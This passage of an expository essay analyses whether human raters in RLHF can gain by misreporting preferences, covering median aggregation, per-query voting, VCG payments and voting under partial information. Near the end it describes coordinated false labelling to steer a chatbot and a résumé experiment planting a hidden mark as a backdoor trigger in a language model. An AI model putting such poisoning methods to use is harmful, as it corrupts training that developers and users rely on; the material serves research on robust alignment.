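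In two or more dimensions, requiring preferences to have a single peak is no longer enough to avoid dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Dutta, Peters and Sen, who allowed people to have any smooth, rounded single-peaked preferences over a continuous range of outcomes. Even with this restriction, a rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimity must be a random dictatorship. To avoid this, a rule needs some way to treat the dimensions separately.

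### A median for every feature

The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues takes the median of the raters' estimated weights separately for each feature. To allow for sampling error, it puts a margin around each rater's estimated weights and finds every set of medians that weights within those margins could produce. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across those sets.

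Suppose three raters' estimated weights on warmth are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, each with a margin of error of 0.5. The true weights could be as low as −0.7, −0.2 and 0.4, with a median of −0.2, or as high as 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4, with a median of 0.8. Since the true median could be negative or positive, the method makes the chatbot neither warm nor cold. With about six times as many labels, the margin would shrink to 0.2 and the median would be between 0.1 and 0.5. The method would then make the chatbot as warm as possible.

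The guarantee of near-honesty assumes that training can adjust each feature independently. If we plot each policy by its average amount of every feature, the achievable policies must fill a box. With two features that each run from −1 to 1, training must be able to reach every point in the square, including the corner where both are at their maximum. The guarantee also assumes that raters' values are linear.

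The method can fail when more of one feature means less of another. Suppose a chatbot has 100 words to divide between facts and reassurance. The table shows how much each rater would value an answer that is all facts or all reassurance.

| | Facts | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

Reassurance has the higher median, so it gets all 100 words, and rater 1 receives a value of 1. If she claims to value facts at 4, the median for facts rises to 4, the chatbot gives only facts, and she receives 2. This lie works even if the method has every rater's exact reported weights. In a box, the lie would gain her nothing, because the chatbot would provide as much as possible of both.

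When the box assumption holds, a rater's gain from lying stays within the limit given earlier. That limit is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, so it is looser when her comparisons cover the possible policies poorly (a large κ). The formula also omits a constant that can be large. In the proof, this constant grows exponentially with the size of the largest possible reward, and it is about thirty times greater when that reward is 5 than when it is 1.

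The survey of 15,000 people also tested 21 language models, and all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which is a reason to worry about κ. If developers generate both responses in a pair with the same model, the two will rarely differ much along these dimensions, and labels will contain little information about what raters want there. The guarantee is therefore weakest on some of the questions that divide people most.

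### How much welfare the median can lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how much worse the method's policy $\hat\pi$ can be than the best policy $\pi^*$, as measured by the raters' average utility. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss with k honest raters is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here C stands for constants, and κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy for the rater whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term is the loss from following the median when welfare depends on the average. The second is the loss from estimating weights with a limited number of labels.

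Quadrupling the number of raters roughly halves the first term but roughly quadruples the second. Each rater would then have to label sixteen times as many comparisons to bring the second term back to its original size. The bound therefore gives little information about projects in which thousands of people label a few pairs each.

The first term also depends on an assumption that the theorem does not state clearly. In the proof, raters' weights are random, and their median is supposed to approach their average as the number of raters grows. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people put a weight of 0.1 on warmth and 40% put a weight of −1. With enough raters, the median will be 0.1 and the average −0.34. The method will then make the chatbot as warm as possible, although a cold one would give higher average utility. Recruiting more raters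 doesn't correct this.

So the box assumption makes honesty nearly optimal, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting policy is good for the group. For that, the median and the average should at least have the same sign on each important feature. This seems likely when people mostly agree about what is better and differ in how much they care. It is less likely when a minority strongly objects to something the majority mildly likes.

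### A menu for each rater

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a general test for whether a rule is strategyproof, which uses menus and is adapted from work by Barberà and Peleg. A rater's menu lists every result she could bring about by changing her report while the others' reports stay fixed. The rule is strategyproof exactly when every rater's honest report always gets her the result she likes best on her menu.

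If reporting honestly always gets her the best item on the menu, she can't gain by lying, because every lie also leads to an item on that menu. Conversely, if reporting honestly ever got her anything worse than the best item, she could gain by submitting a report that leads to the best one.

We can use the test to compare medians with averages. Suppose two evaluators rate a response 4 and 8, and the rule takes the median. A third evaluator can bring about any result from 4 to 8, and an honest report gets her the one closest to her own view. If the other two both say 6, the result is 6 whatever she reports. If the rule takes the average instead and the others both say 6, she can bring about any result from 4 to about 7.3. If she thinks the response deserves a 3, she likes 4 best, but an honest report gets her 5, so the average fails the test.

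Designing a rule that passes for every rater at once is harder. Wojtowicz and colleagues' query-by-query voting passes by holding a separate vote on each two-way choice the model faces. For each query, the rule uses a rater's reported weights to work out which response she would prefer, and counts that as her vote. It ignores how strong the preference is, so exaggeration has no effect.

Rater n's average value from the results is

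$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\,(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\big].$$

Each $s_{z,i}$ is 1 if rater i votes for the first response to query z and −1 if she votes for the second. The function $f_z$ turns the votes into a result between −1 (always give the second response) and 1 (always give the first). The last factor is how much more rater n values the first response than the second. Almost any rule for counting votes will do, provided that extra support never hurts a response and a response with unanimous support always wins.

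Rater n's vote on one query affects only that query's term in the average. If she prefers the first response, the term grows as $f_z$ grows, so she should vote for that response. An honest report casts the best vote on every query, so no false report can give her more in total.

Developers could use different counting rules for different topics. They might settle recipe questions by simple majority, require a two-thirds majority for one side of a political question, and count only doctors' votes on medical questions. Random dictatorship also belongs to this family, with $f_z$ as an average of the votes.

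Ignoring how strongly raters hold their preferences has a drawback. The table shows how much three raters value adding a warning to a chatbot's medical, legal and financial answers, compared with leaving it out.

| | Medical | Legal | Financial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Each warning wins by two votes to one, so the chatbot adds all three. Every rater would have been better off with no warnings. The Stanford chapter *Aggregation* notes that this is a general weakness of voting on issues separately.

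As with random dictatorship, a single model can give every rater the same average value as the separate votes would, or come as close as developers like. But that model may answer some queries differently from the vote on them.

### Are preferences linear?

Unlike the median method, query-by-query voting doesn't require a box, but both methods require linear values. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the linearity requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because developers can add features. For example, if a rater likes medium-length answers best, a feature that marks such answers would make her preference linear.

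However, adding such features can break the box assumption. For example, a chatbot can't make its answers as long as possible while keeping them at medium length. A richer set of features may therefore describe raters better but weaken the median method's guarantee.

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' data, people mostly disagreed about how strongly they preferred an option when the topic was kidney allocation or food donations, but about which option they preferred when it was trolley problems or chatbot responses. When people prefer the same option and differ only in how strongly, votes on separate queries are close to unanimous and no one has much reason to lie. Incentives to lie seem harder to rule out for chatbot responses.

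For the chatbot data, they reduced each response to 15 interpretable features, and they don't claim that 15 would be enough in practice. They also warn that if the features leave out something people care about, or if training changes the model's internal representation, their guarantees apply only to an approximation. Ghafouri and colleagues make the more basic argument that researchers still lack the tools to tell how far a given label reflects a stable preference. A linear model can fit answers that people made up on the spot, so a good fit would not show that raters have the preferences these methods assume.

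### When one answer depends on another

Separate votes can go wrong even with two yes-or-no questions. Suppose raters decide whether a chatbot may joke about the leader of party A and whether it may joke about the leader of party B. One rater enjoys political jokes but wants the chatbot to be even-handed. Her first choice is for it to joke about both leaders, followed by neither, only A's, and only B's. With the answer for A's leader first, her ranking is yes-yes, no-no, yes-no, no-yes.

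The other raters are tied on the first question and have already settled the second as no. She most wants the chatbot to joke about both A and B, so her honest vote on the first question is yes. The chatbot then jokes about A but not B, her third choice. If she falsely votes no, it jokes about neither, her second choice.

This doesn't contradict Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof, because their model excludes her preferences. It gives each answer a fixed value and adds them up. She prefers yes-yes to no-yes, so jokes about A would need a positive value, but she also prefers no-no to yes-no, so they would need a negative one.

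As with votes on a chatbot's principles, separate majority votes are safe only when preferences are separable. *Aggregation* explains that, in that case, the strategyproof rules that can reach every combination of answers are exactly those that settle each question by its own vote. Each question can have its own list of groups whose support is enough for a yes. For example, a yes on one question might need any two of three raters, while a yes on another might need a doctor and any other rater.

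Changing the voting procedure doesn't easily solve the rater's problem. If the company announces the result on B before the vote on A, she can safely vote for what she wants on A. But raters would then have a reason to vote falsely on B to influence the later vote. The company could instead hold one vote on the four combinations, but if raters could rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply again.

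There are good reasons to doubt that preferences about chatbots are separable. *Aggregation* gives the example of helpfulness and harmlessness, since a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk. The risk a person will accept could well depend on how much the response helps the user. Even-handedness raises a similar problem across prompts, because a rater can't tell whether one answer is even-handed without knowing how the chatbot treats the other side.

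Researchers can't tell from standard RLHF data how common such preferences are across prompts. A rater who sees two possible replies to a request for a joke about A can say which is better, but she can't make her answer depend on how the chatbot will treat B. Her labels may look compatible with separable preferences even if her preferences aren't separable. To find out, researchers would have to show people pairs of answers, one to each of two prompts, and ask them to compare whole pairs.

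### Paying for influence

Economists also often restrict preferences by assuming that people will trade outcomes against money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes this as the setting in which people's utilities "can be expressed in monetary terms". The theorem then no longer applies, because an outcome consists of a model and everyone's payments, and a person can't hold just any ranking of such outcomes. For example, if two outcomes differ only in how much she pays, she always prefers the one in which she pays less.

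Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, use this assumption to make honest reporting a dominant strategy. In their setting, several groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The developer then trains the model that maximises the groups' total reported value, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

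Without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences. If it places at least some value on every response but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating how much it likes its least favourite response. The trained model then gives that response less often and more often gives others that the group prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that this works whatever the other groups report, as long as the drift penalty keeps every response possible.

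Their solution is an extension of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the cost that their participation imposes on others. Write $A_{-i}(\theta)$ for the total reported value of model θ to every group except i, minus the drift penalty. If $\theta^*$ is the model that the developer trains for everyone and $\theta_{-i}$ the one it would have trained without group i, then group i pays

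$$p_i = A_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - A_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on what group i reports. After paying, the group is left with its own true value from $\theta^*$, plus $A_{-i}(\theta^*)$, minus an amount it can't change. Training maximises the total of everyone's reported values, so the group does best by reporting its true values.

We can apply this to the earlier example of a rater who pretended to dislike warmth. If both raters are honest, rater 1 pays nothing for response a, because rater 2 would have chosen it anyway. If rater 1 lies to get response b, which is worth 0.75 to her, she pays the 0.50 that rater 2 loses. That leaves her with 0.25 instead of the 0.50 she would have had by being honest.

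### Profitable lies in simulated fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with versions of Llama-2 7B, an older open-weight language model from Meta. In one test, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a funny one. In another, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers avoided a full training run for every possible report by combining models that were each trained for a single goal and choosing the best mixture. A group could gain by overstating its size or reporting more extreme preferences when there were no payments, but none of the lies the researchers tried did better than honest reporting once payments were added.

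They also calculated results for three groups that wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively, using another paper's published scores for a set of models. The table shows two of these games from the helpfulness group's point of view. In the second lie, the group doubles its own scores and subtracts the other groups' scores.

| Group sizes and report | Value to the group | Payment | Value minus payment | Total value to all groups |
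|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 3: honest | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5 and 3: claims to be twice as large | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3, 1 and 4: honest | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 5.37 |
| 3, 1 and 4: reports extreme preferences | 2.66 | 3.70 | −1.04 | 3.54 |

Without payments, each lie would have more than tripled the group's value and reduced the total by about a third. Smaller lies sometimes had no effect. In the first game, the group could claim to be one and a half times its actual size without changing which model was best.

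Sun and colleagues also simulated 100,000 random games with five groups and ten possible responses. One group moved 0.1 of its reported value from its least favourite response to its favourite. On average, this raised the value it got from the model by about 0.018, but after payments it was about 0.006 worse off than if it had reported honestly.

No people took part in these experiments. The researchers assumed what each group wanted and calculated what it would gain by lying. The results show that groups could gain by lying with realistic models, but not that anyone would lie.

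The same calculations also give some evidence against the box assumption. If the achievable policies filled a box, some model would be best on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once. When the helpfulness group of four claimed to have twelve members, it got the highest value possible, 4. The total for all three groups was also 4, so the other two got nothing. The most helpful model available was therefore the worst on both harmlessness and humour. The set of candidates was small, though, so a better compromise may exist outside it.

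### Would people accept the price?

Calculating these payments exactly takes a lot of computation, because for each group the developer has to train an extra model that leaves that group out. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run instead, but this no longer guarantees honesty. Another option is to stop the extra runs early. This preserves the incentive to be honest, but the developer may owe money to some groups.

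AI companies normally pay raters rather than charge them, but in theory they could still build charges into that pay, because adding a fixed payment doesn't change which report is best for the rater. A company could pay each rater $100 and deduct the loss her report caused the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless describe payments as often impractical, and designed their median method to work without them.

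The assumption about money is reasonable for a few hospitals that share the cost of a model, but it fits public disputes about chatbots less well. Someone who believes that a chatbot must never help people build bombs may refuse to name a price for giving way. A wealthy activist can also afford more influence than a poor one who cares just as much, so the outcome with the highest total value in dollars may not be the best one for people.

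Sun and colleagues' version also restricts how much is at stake for each person. They scale every group's reward model, for example so that a member's favourite response is always worth exactly 1. The payments make honesty optimal only if people's actual values fit that scale. If three people care ten times as much about the model as everyone else, they would do best to report that they are a group of thirty.

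## Must raters know how their labels change the model?

A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually can't see anyone else's labels and may not know how the company will use hers. Contrary to a common objection, this doesn't stop the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from applying to her. A procedure is manipulable if, in some possible situation, a rater would get a result she prefers by giving a false label, whether or not anyone could recognise that situation. Ignorance might still leave her with no reason to lie, though. Voting theorists have studied when it does, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of lie.

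### What a rater would have to find out

In the earlier example with four responses, rater 3 made the chatbot switch from B to A by marking C and D as better than B. To be sure this would work, she had to know the other raters' labels. If they had both ranked the responses C, A, B, D, A would have tied with C and won the tie-break when she labeled honestly. The same lie would have made C win.

She also had to know that she would get the B–C and B–D pairs, and that the company fits the reward model to the raw labels rather than to majority verdicts. She had to know how the scores affect the chatbot's behaviour too, because the lie can hurt her if the chatbot varies its answers.

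The table lists what different people could plausibly learn. Its entries are inferred from how companies organise the work, not from surveys of raters.

| | Paid rater | Ordinary user | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's labels | Rarely, though she may hear when hers disagree | No, but she can guess which answers are popular | Its own members' labels, and guesses about the rest |
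| The pairs shown | Her own | Her own, on prompts she wrote | Its members' pairs, pooled |
| The fitting method | Her guidelines, but seldom the training method | Whatever the company publishes | Published papers and leaks, with experts to read them |
| How scores become behaviour | Little, unless she knows which model she is training | Impressions from using the chatbot | Systematic tests of each release |

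Outsiders can probably learn the fitting method most easily. The developers of the HelpSteer3 dataset, for example, published their rule for discarding outlying scores.

### When any lie could backfire

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied a cautious voter who lies only if the lie can never leave her worse off and might leave her better off. They represent her knowledge as the set of all combinations of other votes that she can't rule out. If the set contains only one combination, she has full information, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. They prove that if she knows nothing about the other votes, she has no such lie under the Borda count or under any rule that always selects an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes.

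The Borda result carries over to pairwise labels if every rater labels every pair and the chatbot always gives the highest-scoring response. Each false label takes a win from a response the rater likes more and gives it to one she likes less. So any set of false labels must leave some response x with fewer wins and some response y, which she likes less, with more. If there are enough other raters, their labels could put x just ahead of y and the rest far behind, in which case her false labels would make y win instead of x.

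A little information can give a cautious voter a reason to lie. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia point out that under most rules she still has no reason to if she knows only who is currently winning. But under most rules that award points by rank, she may have one if she knows the current scores. She might see that her favourite is too far behind to win, and support a less preferred option that can still win. A company that showed raters a running count of each response's wins would give them this kind of information.

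They also found that hiding a little information can make a safe lie hard to compute. For the Borda count, the problem is NP-hard even if the voter is missing at most four pairwise preferences from each of the other votes, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardness offers little protection in small cases. With four responses and two other raters, a computer could check all 64 sets of labels against at most 256 possibilities for the missing preferences almost instantly. The difficulty also depends on what the manipulator wants to compute. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) contrasts this result with a related problem, Strong Manipulation, which is easy in most of the cases the paper covers.

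A rater can gain by exaggerating even if she doesn't know how the others label. Suppose a trained model gives each of two responses as often as the labels favour it. A rater who always marks her favourite then makes it more common, whatever the other raters do. The groups in Sun and colleagues' model can gain by understating how much they like their least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. In both cases, the liar needs to know roughly how training works but doesn't need to know anyone else's preferences.

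### Playing the odds

A less cautious rater might risk a lie if she expects to gain from it on average. Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, studied when honesty maximises every voter's expected utility, given her beliefs about the other voters and assuming that they vote honestly. Many rules meet this condition if voters think that all rankings are equally likely. But for almost any other beliefs that treat the other voters' rankings as independent of one another, only dictatorships meet it.

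A symmetry argument helps explain why uniform beliefs are so favourable to honest labelling. Suppose a rater likes A best, then B, then C, and is considering falsely marking C as better than B. If she has no idea which of B and C is more popular, the lie can't improve A's chances on average, because for any situation in which it helps A, there is an equally likely one, with B and C swapped, in which it hurts A. The lie therefore only makes C more likely and B less likely. The argument also works for pairwise labels, as long as training treats the responses alike.

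She needs only a moderately good guess to break the symmetry. In the earlier example with ten raters, B was the most popular response, and this lie gained her about 0.015 on average. If B and C swapped places in the other raters' labels, the same lie would lose her about 0.023 on average. So lying helps her on average if she is more than about 61% sure that B is the popular one. She could become that confident without seeing any labels, by asking a few friends which answer they prefer.

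Letting the rule use chance doesn't help much. In *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2015) study rules under which honesty is optimal for any voter who sees the others as independent draws from one population, whatever the voter believes about that population. This is a natural way for a rater to think about thousands of strangers. Such a rule must be close to a random dictatorship if it treats voters alike and each option wins with near certainty in at least one case where everyone ranks it first. The second condition is very weak, but training with a strong drift penalty may still fail it, so the result fits best when the model closely follows raters who agree.

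However, a company needs honesty to be optimal only for the beliefs its raters hold, not for every belief. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) defines a general class of natural beliefs for which honest voting is achievable. Majumdar and Roy (2021), in *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, also found that with two voters, some rules that use chance make honesty optimal on average without being random dictatorships. These rules treat both voters alike and never select an option when both prefer another. The result covers only two voters, though, and a typical labelling project has many more raters.

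Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a voter can gain by voting strategically with only partial information. They trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They gave each network its own voter's preferences and one other kind of information, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes or which candidate in each pair a majority preferred.

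Given only the majorities, sufficiently large networks gained by manipulating all eight voting methods tested, in two of the three models of how preferences vary. The gains differed greatly between methods. The Borda count was among the easiest to exploit, while instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was much more resistant. With six candidates, being given only each candidate's number of first places hardly helped the networks except under plurality.

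The Borda finding matters for RLHF because fitted scores can follow the Borda count. It is compatible with the finding that a voter who knows nothing has no safe lie under that count, since these networks had some information and could accept occasional losses. They had also practised on many elections drawn from the same distribution, an advantage few raters would have. Holliday and colleagues note that one voter can almost never change the result when thousands vote.

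### Hiding the rule

In *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, Holliday and Pacuit (2019) assumed the opposite, that a voter knows how everyone else votes but not which of several methods will decide the election. They call a lie *sure* if it improves the result under every method she considers possible, and *safe* if it never makes the result worse and might make it better.

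Voters who don't know which voting rule will be used may have no lie that is sure to help them. Suppose four voters rank three candidates without knowing whether the chair will use the Borda count or Nanson's method, which repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores. Some voter could gain by lying in 25% of all possible elections of this size under the Borda count, and in 15% under Nanson's method. But no lie in any of these elections would help a voter under both methods.

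This protection can fail with four candidates. Suppose one voter ranks them a, b, c, d, another ranks them b, d, c, a, and the remaining two rank them c, a, b, d. Candidate c wins under ten of the eleven methods that Holliday and Pacuit study. If the first voter instead reports b, d, c, a, all ten methods give a tie between b and c, which she prefers to a win for c. She therefore has a reason to misreport her ranking even if she doesn't know which of the ten methods the chair will use.

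Safe lies are harder to eliminate, and uncertainty about the voting method sometimes makes them more common. For example, with three candidates and seven voters, some voter has a safe lie in more elections when she doesn't know whether the method is the Borda count or instant runoff than when she does. This can happen because a lie that helps under one method and does nothing under the other is still worth trying.

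Rater 3 could be in that position. If she is sure that the chatbot always gives the top-scoring response, and unsure only whether the company uses raw labels or majority verdicts, she can lie safely. Lying is riskier if the company might use a drift penalty that keeps the answers varied, especially if she likes B almost as much as A. Uncertainty about how scores affect the chatbot's behaviour may deter her more than uncertainty about how the company counts labels.

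Keeping the rule secret also makes a procedure less transparent. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that the organiser could reveal the method after the vote, and say that the organiser should have to choose it before seeing the ballots. It makes sense for an AI company to choose its fitting method before seeing the labels too, because it could otherwise try several methods on the same labels and keep the model it liked best.

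### Lies that require only the rule

Some people may compare only the best and worst possible results of each report instead of working through every case. Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, call a profitable lie *obvious* if either its best or its worst possible result is better than the corresponding result of honesty. To find such a lie, a person needs to know which results each report could lead to, but not how likely they are.

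*Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) applies this idea to voting and shows that the Borda count, plurality and many other rules are not obviously manipulable. With enough voters, one ballot can't rule out any option under these rules, so honesty and lying have the same best and worst cases. This carries over to RLHF with thousands of raters if the chatbot always gives the top-scoring response. But the standard is low, because plurality meets it even though, as Aziz and Lam point out, people generally regard plurality as one of the easiest rules to manipulate.

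Obvious lies can exist when there are few voters and many options. Suppose three raters each reject one of five responses, and the chatbot gives the first response on a fixed list that nobody rejected. One rater's fourth choice is at the top of the list and her last choice is at the bottom. If she honestly rejects her last choice, she may get her fourth. If she rejects her fourth choice instead, she gets her third choice or better, because at least two responses survive and the one at the bottom of the list can't win. To see this, she needs to know the list, but not how the other two raters will vote.

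Exaggeration is also obvious in this sense. If the model gives each of two responses as often as the labels favour it, a rater improves both her best case and her worst case by always marking her favourite.

Groups can find obvious lies that individuals can't. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) studies coalitions whose members know one another's preferences but not how outsiders will vote. The Borda example with colours shows how this could work. Three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green. If all three vote honestly, the other two can make red win. But if two of the three keep blue first and put red last, blue gets at least 6 points, and neither red nor green can get more than 6, however the other two vote. If ties go to the colour that comes first alphabetically, blue is certain to win.

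The three raters have to coordinate, because if all of them put red last, green could get 7 points and beat blue. If they split their last-place rankings the right way, they need no information about the other two raters. The same three could also do this with pairwise labels.

Arribillaga and colleagues also prove a general result for rules that always select an option if more than half the voters rank it first. Under these rules, no coalition of less than half the voters has an obvious lie. If there are at least three voters and three options, some bare majority does have one, except when there are exactly four voters and three options. The Copeland rule, which RLHF follows when developers take a majority verdict on each pair, is one of these rules. A bare majority of thousands of raters would be hard to organise, but if only three people rate each prompt, a majority is just two of them.

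### Can a company rely on ignorance?

In their paper on AI alignment, Conitzer and colleagues accept that raters might have less incentive to lie if they don't know how their labels change the model. But designers often cannot guarantee this ignorance, they write, "just as we often cannot guarantee computer security through obscurity". Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Engineers generally prefer designs that stay safe even if an attacker knows everything except a secret key, which they can replace if it leaks.

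In RLHF, the other raters' labels are somewhat like a secret key, because they are new in each round and a company can keep them private fairly easily. The fitting method is more like the design of a security system, which employees can take to a rival or describe in a paper. A security engineer can often replace an obscure design with one that is safe even when everyone understands it. But where the theorem's conditions hold, the only strategyproof replacements for a fitting method have a dictator or at most two possible outcomes. Keeping labels private may therefore be one of the better protections available, even though it comes with no guarantee.

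Not knowing how labels change the model does little to stop crude tactics. Someone who hates being lectured by chatbots could mark down every answer that contains a moral warning, even when she thinks the answer is better overall. She doesn't need to know the other labels or the fitting method, only that training tends to make rejected kinds of answer rarer. This tactic can backfire, because the model may learn to be careless if most of the answers with warnings are also the more careful ones. But she may well not know about this risk, in which case it won't deter her.

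The objection is more convincing for precise lies like rater 3's. A paid rater working alone would rarely know which response was the main rival to her favourite, and a wrong guess could help a response she likes even less. Even if she cared a lot about the model, she would often do better to label honestly.

An organised group can learn more than a single rater from one release to the next. If its members use their labels to push a chatbot towards one side of a political question, they can ask the next release that question many times and compare its answers with the old model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,600 answers from each model. For a rise to 51%, they would need about 39,000. The rater in an earlier example who exaggerated among 100 raters moved the rate by 0.27 percentage points. She would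 need over half a million answers from each model to detect that, so she could hardly learn anything this way.

A new release also differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to the group's labels. The group could partly account for this by choosing ten of twenty topics at random, labelling falsely only on those, and checking whether the model changed more on them than on the other ten. But the model can generalise from false labels on one topic to its answers on others, which could make the difference harder to detect.

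Opponents can learn from releases too, and may start labelling strategically if they discover what the group is doing. Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018), in *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?*, describe elections in which the equilibrium (a set of votes that nobody wants to change) changes when voters know different things about one another, even though their true preferences stay the same. A labelling tactic that worked for one release might therefore fail for the next, even if the company trained both models in the same way.

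## How much can a few dishonest raters change, and has it happened?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that someone can gain by lying in at least one possible situation. That situation might be common or very rare, and the gain might be too small to notice. Mathematicians have since proved versions of the theorem that quantify how often lying helps, and machine learning researchers have measured how much a model changes when someone alters part of its training data. There seems to be no well-documented public case of raters misreporting their preferences to steer a production model. But AI companies publish very little about their raters, so this is weak evidence that no one has done it.

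### How often a random lie pays

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, suppose that n voters each hold a random ranking of three options, with all six rankings equally likely. One voter then submits another random ranking in place of her own. Her manipulation power, $M_i$, is the chance that this blind lie gets her a result she prefers. They prove that

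$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i \;\geq\; C\,\varepsilon^6.$$

Here ε measures how far the voting rule is from the exceptions in the theorem. If ε is 0.1, turning the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with only two outcomes would require changing its result for at least a tenth of all possible combinations of ballots. C is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule or the number of voters.

The total therefore can't fall to zero as the group grows, although each voter's share of it can. With a thousand voters, the average voter's guaranteed chance is a thousandth of the total. Friedgut and colleagues call their value of C "extremely low". For rules that treat all options alike, they prove a better bound, with ε² and a reasonable constant.

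Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more options, again for rules that treat the options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. With k options, they show that the share of ranking combinations in which some voter could gain by lying is at least

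$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,n^{67}\,k^{166}}.$$

For 30 voters, three options and an ε of 0.1, the bound is about $10^{-232}$, which is useless as an estimate. Mossel and Rácz say the bound is not tight and they didn't try to optimise it. They wanted to show that opportunities to gain by lying can't become exponentially rare as voters or options are added, so a designer can't dismiss them on principle as too rare to matter.

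The true figures for familiar rules are much higher. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, the share of cases in which a particular voter can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With three options, random rankings and alphabetical tie-breaks, a direct calculation gives about 3.6% for 30 voters and 0.4% for 3,000. The chance that at least one voter could gain is about 25% with 30 voters and 3% with 3,000.

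All these results assume that every ranking is equally likely, which makes close contests common. If 3,000 voters instead have a 50% chance of favouring A, 30% of favouring B and 20% of favouring C, A will win by about 600 votes, and one voter will have almost no chance of changing the result. Friedgut and colleagues accept that no such theorem could hold for every distribution of preferences.

The effective number of voters in a labelling project can't be inferred from the size of its workforce, so a few dozen contractors don't necessarily correspond to the 30 voters, or a large project to the 3,000. A project with thousands of raters may assign only three of them to each prompt. If the reward model scored every prompt separately, each prompt would be an election with three voters, and close contests would be very common. Real reward models share what they learn across prompts, so the effective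 number of voters is somewhere between three and the whole workforce.

### When each rater has little influence

Economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a weaker standard than strategyproofness in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). A procedure meets this standard if the most a person could expect to gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This assumes she sees the others' reports as independent random draws from a population where any report is possible. Auctions in which winners pay what they bid fail even this standard, because a bidder does better by bidding below her true value, however many rivals she has.

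Common voting rules pass almost automatically, because one ballot rarely decides a large election. Pooled RLHF also passes if the model gives each response as often as raters mark it. In an earlier example, one of 100 raters always marked A instead of marking it 73% of the time, which raised the model's rate of answering A by 0.27 percentage points. Among 10,000 raters, the same exaggeration would raise it by 0.0027 points.

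However, her honest labels lose influence at the same rate. In the group of 100, labelling honestly instead of tossing a coin moves the model by 0.23 points, and always marking A instead of tossing a coin moves it by 0.50. Exaggeration therefore roughly doubles her influence whatever the size of the group, and takes no more effort than honesty. A large group makes lying pointless for her only if she has some other reason not to lie, such as a guilty conscience or a risk to her job. Azevedo and Budish's standard also concerns people who act alone, and raters who coordinate can have much more influence.

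### The 10% figure

Dai and Fleisig cite a figure of about 10% for how many people have to coordinate. The figure comes from *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023), but the original experiment doesn't support it as a general threshold.

Hardt and colleagues used nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and trained a small language model to tag each one with up to ten IT skills. A group that controlled a random share of the 25,000 training résumés tried to make the model assign a chosen tag to any résumé that contained an inconspicuous mark. In one version, members could change both the text and the tags of their résumés. In the other, they could change only the text, and only on résumés that already had the chosen tag.

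| What the group could change | Share of résumés with the chosen tag | Share of all training résumés | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and tags | n/a | Well below 0.5% | Fewer than 125 |
| Text only, database administrator | 10% | 1% | 250 |
| Text only, web developer | 10% | 2% | 500 |
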